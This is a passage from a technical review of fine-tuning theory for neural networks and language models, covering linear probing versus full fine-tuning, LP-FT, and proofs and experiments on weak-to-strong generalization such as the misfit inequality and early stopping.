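Since the bound depends on how badly the head is aligned at the start, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole model (LP-FT). LP-FT was about ten percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning out-of-distribution and slightly more accurate in-distribution. On Living-17, it moved the features by 0.0011 in-distribution and 0.0009 out-of-distribution, nearly twenty times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

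LP-FT has much less theoretical than empirical support. Kumar and colleagues prove that it has zero out-of-distribution error when the pretrained features are perfect. In that case the probe already has zero training loss, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. They give no upper bound on its error when the features are imperfect. In the two-axis example with poor features, LP-FT would start from the probe's v ≈ 2.14, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning would leave the bad prediction of 2.06 unchanged.

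Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the analysis to transformers by assuming one epoch of training in the lazy regime. They show that the change in an input's features is proportional to the remaining prediction errors and to V₀, the head's weight matrix when fine-tuning begins. Probing first makes those errors smaller, as Kumar and colleagues had argued, but it also makes the head's weights much larger, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as predictions become more confident. The effect of feature movement on the output grows with the square of V₀. If the head's weights are ten times larger, a given change in the output needs only a tenth as much movement in the features.

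Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text classification datasets. On CB, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, probing increased the norm of the head from 0.95 to 24.8. On the similar RTE dataset, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 when starting from a new head and by 4.6 when starting from a probed one. The larger head made the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for ordinary fine-tuning.

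A theorem that assumes frozen features doesn't cover an LP-FT model, even if the model's features barely move. Tomihari and Sato also measured how much of the first change in the model's outputs came through the lower layers. On CB, the share was about 20% for ordinary fine-tuning and practically 100% for LP-FT, because the large head amplifies slight changes in the features. In a variant from *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026), all of the change in the second stage comes through the lower layers because the trained head is kept fixed.

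The lazy assumption also limits the analysis, as Tomihari and Sato acknowledge. In addition, one epoch may not represent a longer run. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, defend the assumption for LLaMA-3-8B by citing a mean weight drift below 0.011, but small weight changes can still alter the gradients.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on N examples and stopped at the right time, has a mean squared error of order 1/√N. One of its theorems covers a model that keeps its original architecture, with no new head. The result concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't conflict with the one by Kumar and colleagues. Early stopping helps by keeping the model from fitting noise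 in the labels, but it cannot supply information about directions that the data leaves out.

### Language models with a new head

Reward models come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, because developers usually build them by attaching a randomly initialised head to a language model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained both versions on human and AI preference data from one collection, then measured how often each ranked the right response higher on held-out pairs from that collection and on two outside benchmarks.

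| Training pairs | Same collection: frozen | Same collection: fine-tuned | HHH-Alignment: frozen | HHH-Alignment: fine-tuned | MT-Bench: frozen | MT-Bench: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model was 3.7 points better on one outside benchmark and equally good on the other. With 40,000 or more, fine-tuning was better on every test. This fits the linear theory, since a larger dataset usually leaves fewer directions that the data doesn't cover, though Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the larger number of trainable parameters. The comparison is not an exact test of the theorem, because the frozen models had a nonlinear head and the main fine-tuning runs used LoRA.

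Freezing the features worked better than unrestrained fine-tuning when data was scarce, but both did worse than a third version, in which the researchers let the features change while also training the original language-model head to keep producing the preferred responses. This extra training discourages changes that would ruin the features for generating text. This version scored 71.9% on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs and 79.8% with 400,000.

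A new head on frozen features does badly even on shifted data when the pretrained features lack the relevant information. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) describes classifiers for economic policy uncertainty, tested on text from a later period than the training data. Using only titles, a fully fine-tuned BERT model had an F1 score of 58.5 (F1 combines precision and recall), while a head on frozen features scored 32.4. The frozen version ranked positive examples above negative ones about half the time, no better than chance.

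On familiar data, fine-tuning's advantage may come partly from a standard probe making poor use of the features. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), full fine-tuning beat an ordinary last-layer probe on all seven text datasets with the largest label budget, by 0.6 to 6.3 points. Yet a classifier written by a language model, using the same frozen encoder, beat full fine-tuning on six of the seven. The method was developed on these datasets, which may inflate its results, and the comparison involves no distribution shift. Still, a probe's weak performance is not enough to show that the features need to change.

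### Language models that keep their original head

Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning normally reuse the language model's existing output layer. Models tuned this way can still lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but the experiments so far don't show that a probe would have avoided the loss.

The linear theory predicts less harm when the head starts close to the right one. If the head in the two-axis example starts at 0.9 instead of 0, fine-tuning ends near v = 0.930 and the model predicts 0.744 on the second axis. The error is 0.056, compared with 0.265 from a zero start. The lower bound falls from 0.2 to 0.038, so perfect features still don't guarantee zero error. For a real language model, nobody knows the ideal head for a new task in advance, so the size of φ is unknown.

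In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama and a Qwen model without adding a head. In one task the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the out-of-distribution test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy on the new rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy on the old rule kept rising.

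The same thing happened on broader benchmarks. After further fine-tuning on reasoning data, Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2.8 points on in-distribution mathematics, but its average on six other tests fell from an early peak of 55.3 to 51.1. It lost 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 4.4 points on a safety benchmark. Reinforcement learning then brought the average back up to 54.6.

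Here, unlike in the linear theorem, stopping early helps. This may be because a model with a working head already handles many unfamiliar inputs and can lose that ability, whereas a model with a zero head starts with no useful predictions. The baselines also differ, since Jin and colleagues compare a model with earlier versions of itself, while Kumar and colleagues compare it with a probe. Finding the early peak requires out-of-distribution test data, because the in-distribution loss keeps improving after the peak.

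Tuning can also cause this kind of damage without a mismatched head. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before tuning. In smaller models, the researchers added random noise to the weights, and the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had been pretrained. Noise involves neither a new head nor a training subspace, so the harm must come from how sensitive the pretrained weights are to change. This result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' expectation that fine-tuning would do more harm as pretrained features improved. However, Springer and colleagues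 did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Keeping a language model's weights fixed does not always improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the model sees examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. The tasks use artificial languages, so the distance between the training language and each test language is known exactly. Fine-tuning did better on the training language. On the other languages, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the training language.

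*Large Decision Models* (2026), a study of language models that choose among lettered options, provides the closest test of a probe without a new head. The researchers trained only the 26 rows of Qwen3.5-9B's output layer that correspond to the letters, about 106,000 weights, and froze everything below. Across 120 combinations of settings, validation accuracy levelled off near 72.8%, and the trained rows recovered little of LoRA's improvement. The researchers conclude that the frozen features limited transfer to other decision tasks. This evidence covers one model and compares the probe with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, but in this case the pretrained features were not good enough for a probe's advantage to appear.

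## Weak-to-strong generalization with a frozen representation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to stand in for a human who supervises a more capable AI system. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student usually became more accurate than the teacher.

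They measured the improvement by how much of the accuracy gap the student closed between its teacher and the same large model trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually closed only about 10%. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole student, whereas the best-known theorem about the effect assumes that the student's representation stays frozen.

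### The misfit theorem and its proof

Let t be the true function, w the weak model's labels and s the student after training. Write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between two functions over the input distribution. Charikar and colleagues prove that

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w).

The student's error is therefore at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, d(s, w). The misfit depends only on the student's predictions and the weak labels, so a developer can estimate it without knowing any correct answers.

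The theorem assumes that the student comes from a convex class of functions of its frozen representation, that this class contains t (realisability), and that training finds the member of the class closest to w. It assumes nothing about the weak model.

The proof treats the student as the projection of the weak labels onto the class. Expanding the square in d(w, t) gives

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)],

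where E is the average over inputs. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To show this, move a small fraction λ of the way from the student to the target, reaching s + λ(t − s). Realisability puts the end of this path in the class, and convexity keeps the rest of the path in it. Because training found the exact minimum, no point on the path is closer to the weak labels than s is. In symbols,

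d(s + λ(t − s), w) − d(s, w) = λ²d(s, t) + 2λE[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero leaves E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

This argument doesn't involve layers or frozen weights. Freezing the representation is just one way to get a convex class whose best member gradient descent can find. For linear heads the inequality is an equality, because one can move from the student directly away from the target and stay in the class, so the last term can't be positive either.

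The proof also requires less than full convexity. It uses only short, straight moves from the student towards the target, and a nearly linear network approximately allows these moves, with an error term.

### Examples in the plane

Suppose there are only two inputs. A function is then a point in the plane whose coordinates are its two predictions. The errors below are sums over the two inputs rather than averages. This doubles every term in the theorem, so the inequality still holds.

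Let the weak labels on two inputs be (1, 0.5) and the target be (0.6, 0), so the teacher's error is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. If the student's class is the horizontal axis, the closest point to the weak labels is (1, 0). The misfit is 0.25 and the student's error is 0.16, which equals 0.41 − 0.25. The student avoids the part of the teacher's error that its class cannot represent, but it keeps the error of 0.4 on the first input.

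| Student's class | Student after training | Misfit | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only (0.6, 0) and (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The line segment joining those two points | (1.05, 0.45) | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Whole plane | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The class with only two points contains the target, and training finds the exact minimum, but the class is not convex. Training selects the wrong point because its squared distance from the weak labels is 0.05, while the target's is 0.41. The student's error is therefore 0.72, higher than its teacher's 0.41. Adding the segment between the two points makes the class convex and restores the inequality, but the guaranteed improvement is only 0.005.

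A two-point class is artificial, but a model that has to select a feature can fail in the same way. Suppose one feature is nonzero only on the first input, another is nonzero only on the second, and the student can use only one of them, so its class consists of the two axes. The target is still (0.6, 0), and the weak labels are (0.5, 0.7). The vertical axis is closer to these labels, so the student learns (0, 0.7). Its error is 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the teacher.

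If the class contains the target and training finds the exact minimum, the student is at least as close to the weak labels as the target is. By the triangle inequality, its root-mean-square error is then at most twice the teacher's, so its squared error is at most four times as large. This weaker bound doesn't depend on convexity, so it also applies to a fully fine-tuned network that meets those two conditions.

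### Finite samples and imperfect features

With n weak labels and features that cannot represent the target exactly, Charikar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

Here ε is the smallest error any member of the class can reach, and C measures the class's complexity. The proof also requires all the functions to stay within fixed bounds. The sample terms shrink slowly, since shrinking a fourth-root term tenfold takes 10,000 times as many labels.

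Even a small ε can leave the gain well below the misfit. If the target in the first example moves from (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.1), just off the horizontal axis, then ε = 0.01. The teacher's error is now 0.32 and the student's is 0.17, so the gain is 0.15, while the misfit is 0.25. The proof's terms for imperfect features add up to 0.21 here, so the bound on the student's error is 0.28, not far below the teacher's error.

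Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem with linear heads on frozen networks. For the synthetic tests, they generated 100 regression tasks and used a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer one as the student. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They found much the same pattern when predicting molecular properties from a frozen transformer's features, and when scoring essays and French reviews.

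The size of the bound was less reliable on real data. For one weak model on ESOL, a dataset of molecular solubility, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, but the student's true error was 1.39, so the extra terms must have been large. Still, this difference was enough to identify the best of eight students on two of the three molecular datasets.

In another test, the researchers swapped the networks so that the teacher had the better representation. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of a gain. The same reversal occurred without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the two-layer network then learned a better representation than the eight-layer one. A developer who knows only the misfit therefore cannot tell whether the student gained or lost accuracy. The inequality depends on the student's features being good enough for the task, and weak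 labels alone do not establish that.

### Other losses and non-convex classes

The same geometry applies to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Given a strictly convex function ψ, the divergence D(x, y) is the amount by which the tangent to ψ at y underestimates ψ(x). Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives squared error, and another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy loss used in classification only by an amount that does not depend on the model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a version of Pythagoras's theorem for Bregman divergences to show that the student's cross-entropy is at most the teacher's minus KL(s‖w).

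The KL divergence depends on the order of s and w. If the student gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, KL(s‖w) is 0.51 but KL(w‖s) is 0.37. Ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(w‖s), whereas the theorem requires the student to minimise KL(s‖w). KL(s‖w) is not convex in the weights of a logistic head, so gradient descent may fail to find the minimum even when the features are frozen.

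Mulgund and Pabbaraju handle non-convex classes by using mixtures of k classifiers, which adds an error of order √(c/k) when there are c possible labels. Their theorem covers more than linear heads, so in principle the k classifiers could be fully fine-tuned networks. A developer would then have to train k networks together, get close to the best possible mixture, and keep the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. If the mixture were flexible enough to reproduce the weak labels, the misfit would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

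Their experiments used linear heads, with GPT-2 as the teacher and larger versions of GPT-2 as students. The students had a lower loss than the teacher on all four text datasets, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. This was partly because the target was not realisable, since even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. When the researchers measured both models against the best strong model instead of the true labels, the gain and the misfit were closer.

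Charikar and colleagues tried a simpler departure from convexity by applying a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function to the output of a linear head. The gain still tracked the misfit, which suggests that the result can hold under some non-convexity. But the representation was frozen throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about full fine-tuning.

The error term in the inequality of Xu and colleagues, which doesn't require convexity, limits how negative the cross term in the proof can be. For squared error, they add

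2 × (student's root-mean-square error) × (root-mean-square gap between the student and its average teacher)

to the right-hand side. The average is over all the teachers that could have produced this student. If only one teacher could have done so, the gap is the square root of the misfit. In the horizontal-axis example, the added term is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. It exceeds the misfit of 0.25, so the inequality does not guarantee the improvement that actually occurs. For the two-point class, it gives a bound of 0.74 on the student's error of 0.72.

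With a single fixed teacher, this inequality guarantees an improvement only if the student's error is less than a quarter of the misfit. Averaging over many possible teachers can shrink the gap and strengthen the guarantee. Xu and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of teachers to approximate that average.

### When fine-tuning can reproduce the weak labels

Full fine-tuning can make the student's class large enough to contain the weak labels, as the whole plane does in the table. The exact minimiser is then s = w, so the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher. The theorem still applies to the set of all functions, which is convex, but its guarantee is trivial there because the student equals the teacher.

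A student trained on a frozen representation can still learn its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues took features for a set of science questions from one of their language models, then trained teachers on some of the features and students on all of them. A student could therefore copy its teacher exactly, and the students barely improved on their teachers. The researchers also trained students on correct labels after flipping some at random to match the teachers' error rate. These students became much more accurate than their labels, because the features contained no information about which labels were wrong.

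The same problem appeared in fine-tuned students when Burns and colleagues added the weak label to every prompt as the questioner's opinion. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the students closed on average 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. On the original tasks, larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. A student that can represent the weak labels therefore won't necessarily reproduce them after a short training run.

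A misfit of zero means that the student and teacher agree on new inputs as well as on the training data. With limited weak labels, a student can fit them all and still disagree with its teacher elsewhere. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show that this alone can produce a gain. Their teacher and student are linear regressions, each with p coefficients. The student trains to convergence on m weak labels, with no penalty on its coefficients.

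If m is smaller than p, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the student takes the smallest one. This amounts to keeping the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the directions spanned by the m inputs, and setting the rest to zero. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student's expected error is

(m/p) × (teacher's error) + (1 − m/p) × (error of predicting zero everywhere).

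In that case the student can beat only a teacher that does worse than predicting zero. But if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a few inputs mostly capture the high-variance directions, which may contain most of the signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate when a student can improve on its teacher in this setting. The student needs enough weak labels to capture the signal, but not so many that it also reproduces the teacher's noise. They cite large experiments on trained language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

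Wu and Sahai study a related effect called benign overfitting, in which a model fits flawed training labels but still predicts well on new inputs. In their setup, the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the problem's parameters, the student either learns to classify correctly or does no better than guessing. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that the student in this analysis starts with better inputs than its teacher, so the gain does not come from limited data alone.

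### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

Early stopping can produce a gain even with unlimited weak labels. When the features are fixed and the head starts at zero, gradient descent on squared error learns faster in directions along which the features vary more. After training for a time τ with very small steps, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψτ) of the teacher's component in a given direction, where ψ is the learning speed in that direction.

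In the earlier example, the weak labels are (1, 0.5) and the target is (0.6, 0). Suppose the student can now reach any point in the plane, but learns the first coordinate at speed 1 and the second at speed 0.01. At τ = 5 it has reached about (0.99, 0.02), and its error is 0.155, slightly below the 0.16 of the student confined to the horizontal axis. Its error rises to 0.26 by τ = 100 and to 0.41 by τ = 1,000, when it has copied the teacher. Stopping early works almost like restricting the class, because the student has had little time to learn the second coordinate.

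This depends on the student learning the right direction first. With the speeds swapped, the student at τ = 5 is near (0.05, 0.50) and has an error of 0.55, which is worse than the teacher's. Early stopping helps when the features make the true function easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that a gain of this kind can occur in random-feature networks, where the student's only advantage is its greater width. A student trained to convergence copies the teacher. They also prove that, even with the best stopping time, the student's error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's, when errors are measured relative to the size of the target. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's could be about 0.0001, but not much lower.

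Oliveira and Paquette show that students can reach this limit. They split the student's error into a bias, which falls as the student learns the target, and a variance, which rises as it fits errors caused by the teacher's random features. Training has to stop after the bias has fallen but before the variance grows large. For example, suppose the input has d dimensions, the teacher has d³ ReLU neurons, and the target is a pure degree-two function on the sphere. The teacher's error is of order 1/d. After a training time of order d³ log d, the student has learned the target and its error is of order 1/d². By about d⁵ log d, it has copied the teacher's mistakes and its error is back to order 1/d. These results assume an infinitely wide student and use a Gaussian approximation to the features. The approximation closely matched the paper's simulations.

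Targets that mix simple and complex parts can prevent the full improvement. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the teacher can learn both parts, but by the time the student has learned the complex part, it also reproduces the teacher's errors on the simple one. The teacher's error is of order 1/d³, and the best student's is of order 1/d⁵ instead of 1/d⁶. In another example, part of the target is too complex for the teacher to learn. The student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, however large d is, because its labels contain almost no information about that part.

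These formulas require fixed features because the features determine which directions the student learns quickly. Full fine-tuning changes these directions, and how quickly the student learns them, during training. The best stopping time for a student with frozen features may therefore be wrong for a fine-tuned student, which may have no good stopping time.

### Probing and full fine-tuning in language models

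Fully fine-tuned students can still show the rise and fall in accuracy that the random-feature theory predicts. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors, well before it finished its first pass through the training data.

On the language tasks, stopping at a point chosen with correct labels closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. It also closed 10 points more than stopping at a point chosen with weak labels, the only option when no correct labels exist. On the reward-modelling data, stopping at the best point added about 5 points. Early stopping could therefore help, but weak labels were a poor guide to when to stop.

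Burns and colleagues had more success with a loss that rewards the student for confident predictions. It replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the gain from stopping training at the best point from about 15 percentage points to about 5. Training with this loss does not minimise the distance to the weak labels, so the misfit theorem does not apply even with a frozen representation.

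Several milder restraints gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning: training a probe before fine-tuning, using LoRA, and increasing weight decay. However, the researchers did not tune these methods carefully, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

When Burns and colleagues froze both the weak and strong models and trained only linear heads, the trends across model sizes resembled those from full fine-tuning. In an image experiment, they trained a linear head on a strong network's frozen features, using labels from an older network with 56.6% accuracy. The head reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The strong network's pretraining used no image labels, so its features must have captured the categories without them.

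Fine-tuning also changed what a probe could extract from the features. Burns and colleagues tested how well each set of features represented the right answer by training linear probes on correct labels for a subset of the language tasks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with correct labels, original features | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
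| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels thus made the correct answers easier to read with a linear probe, and closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning. The probe that reached 78% was trained on correct labels, so its accuracy reflects the quality of the features, not how well a student does when trained only on weak labels. This result is consistent with the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. The misfit theorem assumes a fixed representation, so it cannot explain why training on weak labels improved the representation. Explaining the improvement would require a proof in which the student learns its features.

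## Weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model learns features

When training can change the student's features, a proof has to show that gradient descent finds useful ones. Four papers do this for small networks. They treat a feature as a direction in the input space, and a neuron learns the feature when its weights turn towards that direction. Yao and colleagues, Awano and Suzuki, and Moniri and Hassani assume that the student has already made some progress towards useful features in pretraining, while Oh and colleagues start their student from random weights.

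### Single-index models and the information exponent

In a single-index model, the correct output depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction:

y = f(θ·x).

Here θ is a unit vector and f is the link function. In the simplest version, x has d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. A student of the form f(w·x), with w also a unit vector, must turn w towards θ. Its alignment is w·θ, the cosine of the angle between them. The feature w·x changes during training. An average of two such students is usually not itself a student of this form, so the class isn't convex and the misfit theorem does not apply.

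The shape of f determines how hard θ is to find. We can write f as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent p is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. For example, f(z) = z³ − 3z has p = 3. Linear regression of y on x learns nothing about θ in this case, however much data it has, because the average of z(z³ − 3z) is 3 − 3 = 0.

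Near a random start, the gradient's pull towards θ is roughly proportional to the alignment raised to the power p − 1. A random direction in d dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. The table shows how this affects online training, which uses each example once. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Link function | Information exponent | Relative pull at an alignment of 0.01 | Examples needed when d = 10,000 |
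|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 10⁴ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 0.0001 | 10⁸ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 0.000001 | 10¹² |

Transforming the labels can make the same direction easier to find. For example, the square of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 contains a degree-two component, so training the student on squared labels lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. For any polynomial f, some transformation lowers the exponent to 2 if f is even and to 1 otherwise.

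### A pretrained start near the target

Yao and colleagues study link functions with an exponent of at least 3 and give the student a number of examples proportional to d. They adapt an earlier result to show that a student with a random start then gets no closer to θ in the limit of large d, even if all its labels are correct. With an exponent of 3, learning θ takes about d² examples, far more than this student receives. Any teacher whose alignment with θ stays above a fixed positive number therefore does better than this student.

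To model pretraining, they let the inputs vary more along one direction, v, than along the others. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, recovers v from unlabelled inputs, and the student starts there. If v is close enough to θ, the student begins in a region where

∇L(w)·(w − θ) ≥ μ‖w − θ‖² − φ‖w − θ‖.

L is the student's loss on the weak labels. The constant μ reflects how steeply the loss on correct labels curves upwards around θ, and φ limits how much the weak labels can change the gradient. When w is farther than φ/μ from θ, the right-hand side is positive and a small step against the gradient brings w closer to θ, as if the loss were convex.

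The proof starts with correct labels, for which the loss has curvature of at least 2μ in every direction at θ. Curvature changes continuously, so it stays above μ near θ. Switching to weak labels then lowers the curvature by at most φ‖w − θ‖. The convexity in this argument is that of the loss as a function of the weights, and only near θ, while the class of functions remains non-convex.

Yao and colleagues prove that the student stays inside the region with high probability. With long training, their bound on the student's expected squared distance from θ approaches 2φ²/μ² plus a term proportional to the step size. They call this a saturation bottleneck set by the weak model's bias.

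The bound does not show that the student beats a teacher inside the region. The teacher has the same form as the student, f(u·x) for some unit vector u, so a student at w = u would fit the weak labels perfectly and have zero gradient. Setting w = u in the inequality shows that the teacher is at most φ/μ from θ. If φ/μ = 0.1, the teacher is at most 0.1 from θ, but the bound on the student's distance cannot fall below √0.02, or about 0.14. A student that stays inside the region is closer to θ than a teacher outside it, but the theorem also requires φ to be small compared with μ, and a distant teacher may not meet that condition.

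### The size of the region

The region's angular width stays fixed as d grows, while a random start gets closer to 90 degrees from θ. But the widths that Yao and colleagues can guarantee are small: 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees for three link functions. The largest is for a smoothed ReLU, which has an exponent of 1 and so falls outside the theorem's assumptions. The smallest is for a modified tanh, but their formula gives only about 0.3 degrees for it with the constants they report.

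They attribute these small angles to worst-case estimates and report a region of about 50 degrees in simulation. However, that simulation fixed the alignment between v and θ at 0.65, an angle of 49.5 degrees, so it tested roughly one starting angle and didn't find the edge of the region. At that angle, the measured curvature exceeded the bias φ when the inputs varied strongly along v. But the bias still exceeded the pull towards θ, at 0.218 against 0.185 in the most favourable setting. This doesn't rule out progress, because the bias need not point directly away from θ.

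A more informative set of simulations used 200 dimensions, f(z) = z³ − 3z and a teacher with an alignment of 0.5. Students that started at 0.1 never overtook the teacher. Those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 ended up ahead of it, but they were already closer to θ than the teacher before they saw any weak labels. The best evidence comes from a student that started at about 0.4, behind its teacher, and still overtook it when the learning rate was in the right range. With very long training, students drifted back towards the teacher's level of error, as expected if only the teacher fits the weak labels perfectly.

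Yao and colleagues also tested students built from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. The teachers were one-billion-parameter models from the same families, and each student trained on 4,000 weakly labelled examples about helpfulness or harmlessness. Students built from early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did no better than their teachers. With further pretraining, student accuracy rose above the teacher's and then levelled off.

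Over the first 50 checkpoints, the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained features accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The ordinary evaluation loss accounted for 26% to 45%. Probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise early in pretraining, so some correlation between them is expected.

These tests support the claim that pretraining matters, but they may not involve feature learning. The main text describes the students as linear heads on a frozen backbone, while the appendix calls them fine-tuned. If the backbone stayed frozen, the results show that pretraining improves the starting features, but they don't show how weak labels change those features. Instead of a frozen representation, the theorem assumes that training starts inside the nearly convex region. Checking that condition for a transformer would require identifying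 a single direction that corresponds to θ and then measuring the region around it.

### Learning one task without losing others

A student may also have an advantage because it has abilities its teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to one language. In their model, the correct output is the sum of an easy function of one direction, which has an exponent of 1, and a hard function of another direction, which has a higher exponent.

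The teacher starts from random weights, takes one gradient step on correct labels, and aligns only with the easy direction. Pretraining has already aligned the student's weights with the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the teacher's labels, the student has some alignment with both directions.

Their theorem doesn't keep the representation frozen, but it allows only a single training step of limited size, starting from weights that already contain the hard direction. They warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget that direction. They don't prove that the student's error is lower than the teacher's, and real fine-tuning takes far more than one step.

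Awano and Suzuki follow the student through many steps. Moniri and Hassani's student starts with no knowledge of the direction its teacher passes on, but here pretraining has already given the student partial knowledge of the target task. The true reward is a sum of terms, one for each of K tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

Pretraining has narrowed each direction to an s-dimensional subspace, where s is much smaller than d. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Neurons for the target task start in random directions that lie almost entirely within that task's subspace. In the intended setting, the other neurons already point close to their own tasks' directions. The teacher is a smaller network that specialises in the target task.

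At each step, the student samples an input from its own distribution, which lies almost entirely in the target task's subspace, and the teacher scores that input. The algorithm clips the score r to a narrow range around zero and replaces it with r·eʳ. It then updates the student's first-layer weights so that the student's output correlates more strongly with the transformed score, and rescales each neuron's weights to unit length.

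The transformation helps because r·eʳ is close to r + r² when r is small, and the square adds the degree-two component that the original reward lacks. (The proof assumes that the target's link function is even.) The pull towards the target direction is then proportional to the alignment instead of a higher power of it. Starting in the subspace also raises the initial alignment from about 1/√d to 1/√s, and sampling inputs from it removes most of the noise from the other dimensions.

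As a result, a constant fraction of the target neurons align with the right direction after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. About s steps would be enough if every input lay in the subspace, but occasional inputs from outside it can move a neuron away from the right direction, and the proof requires a smaller learning rate to control this.

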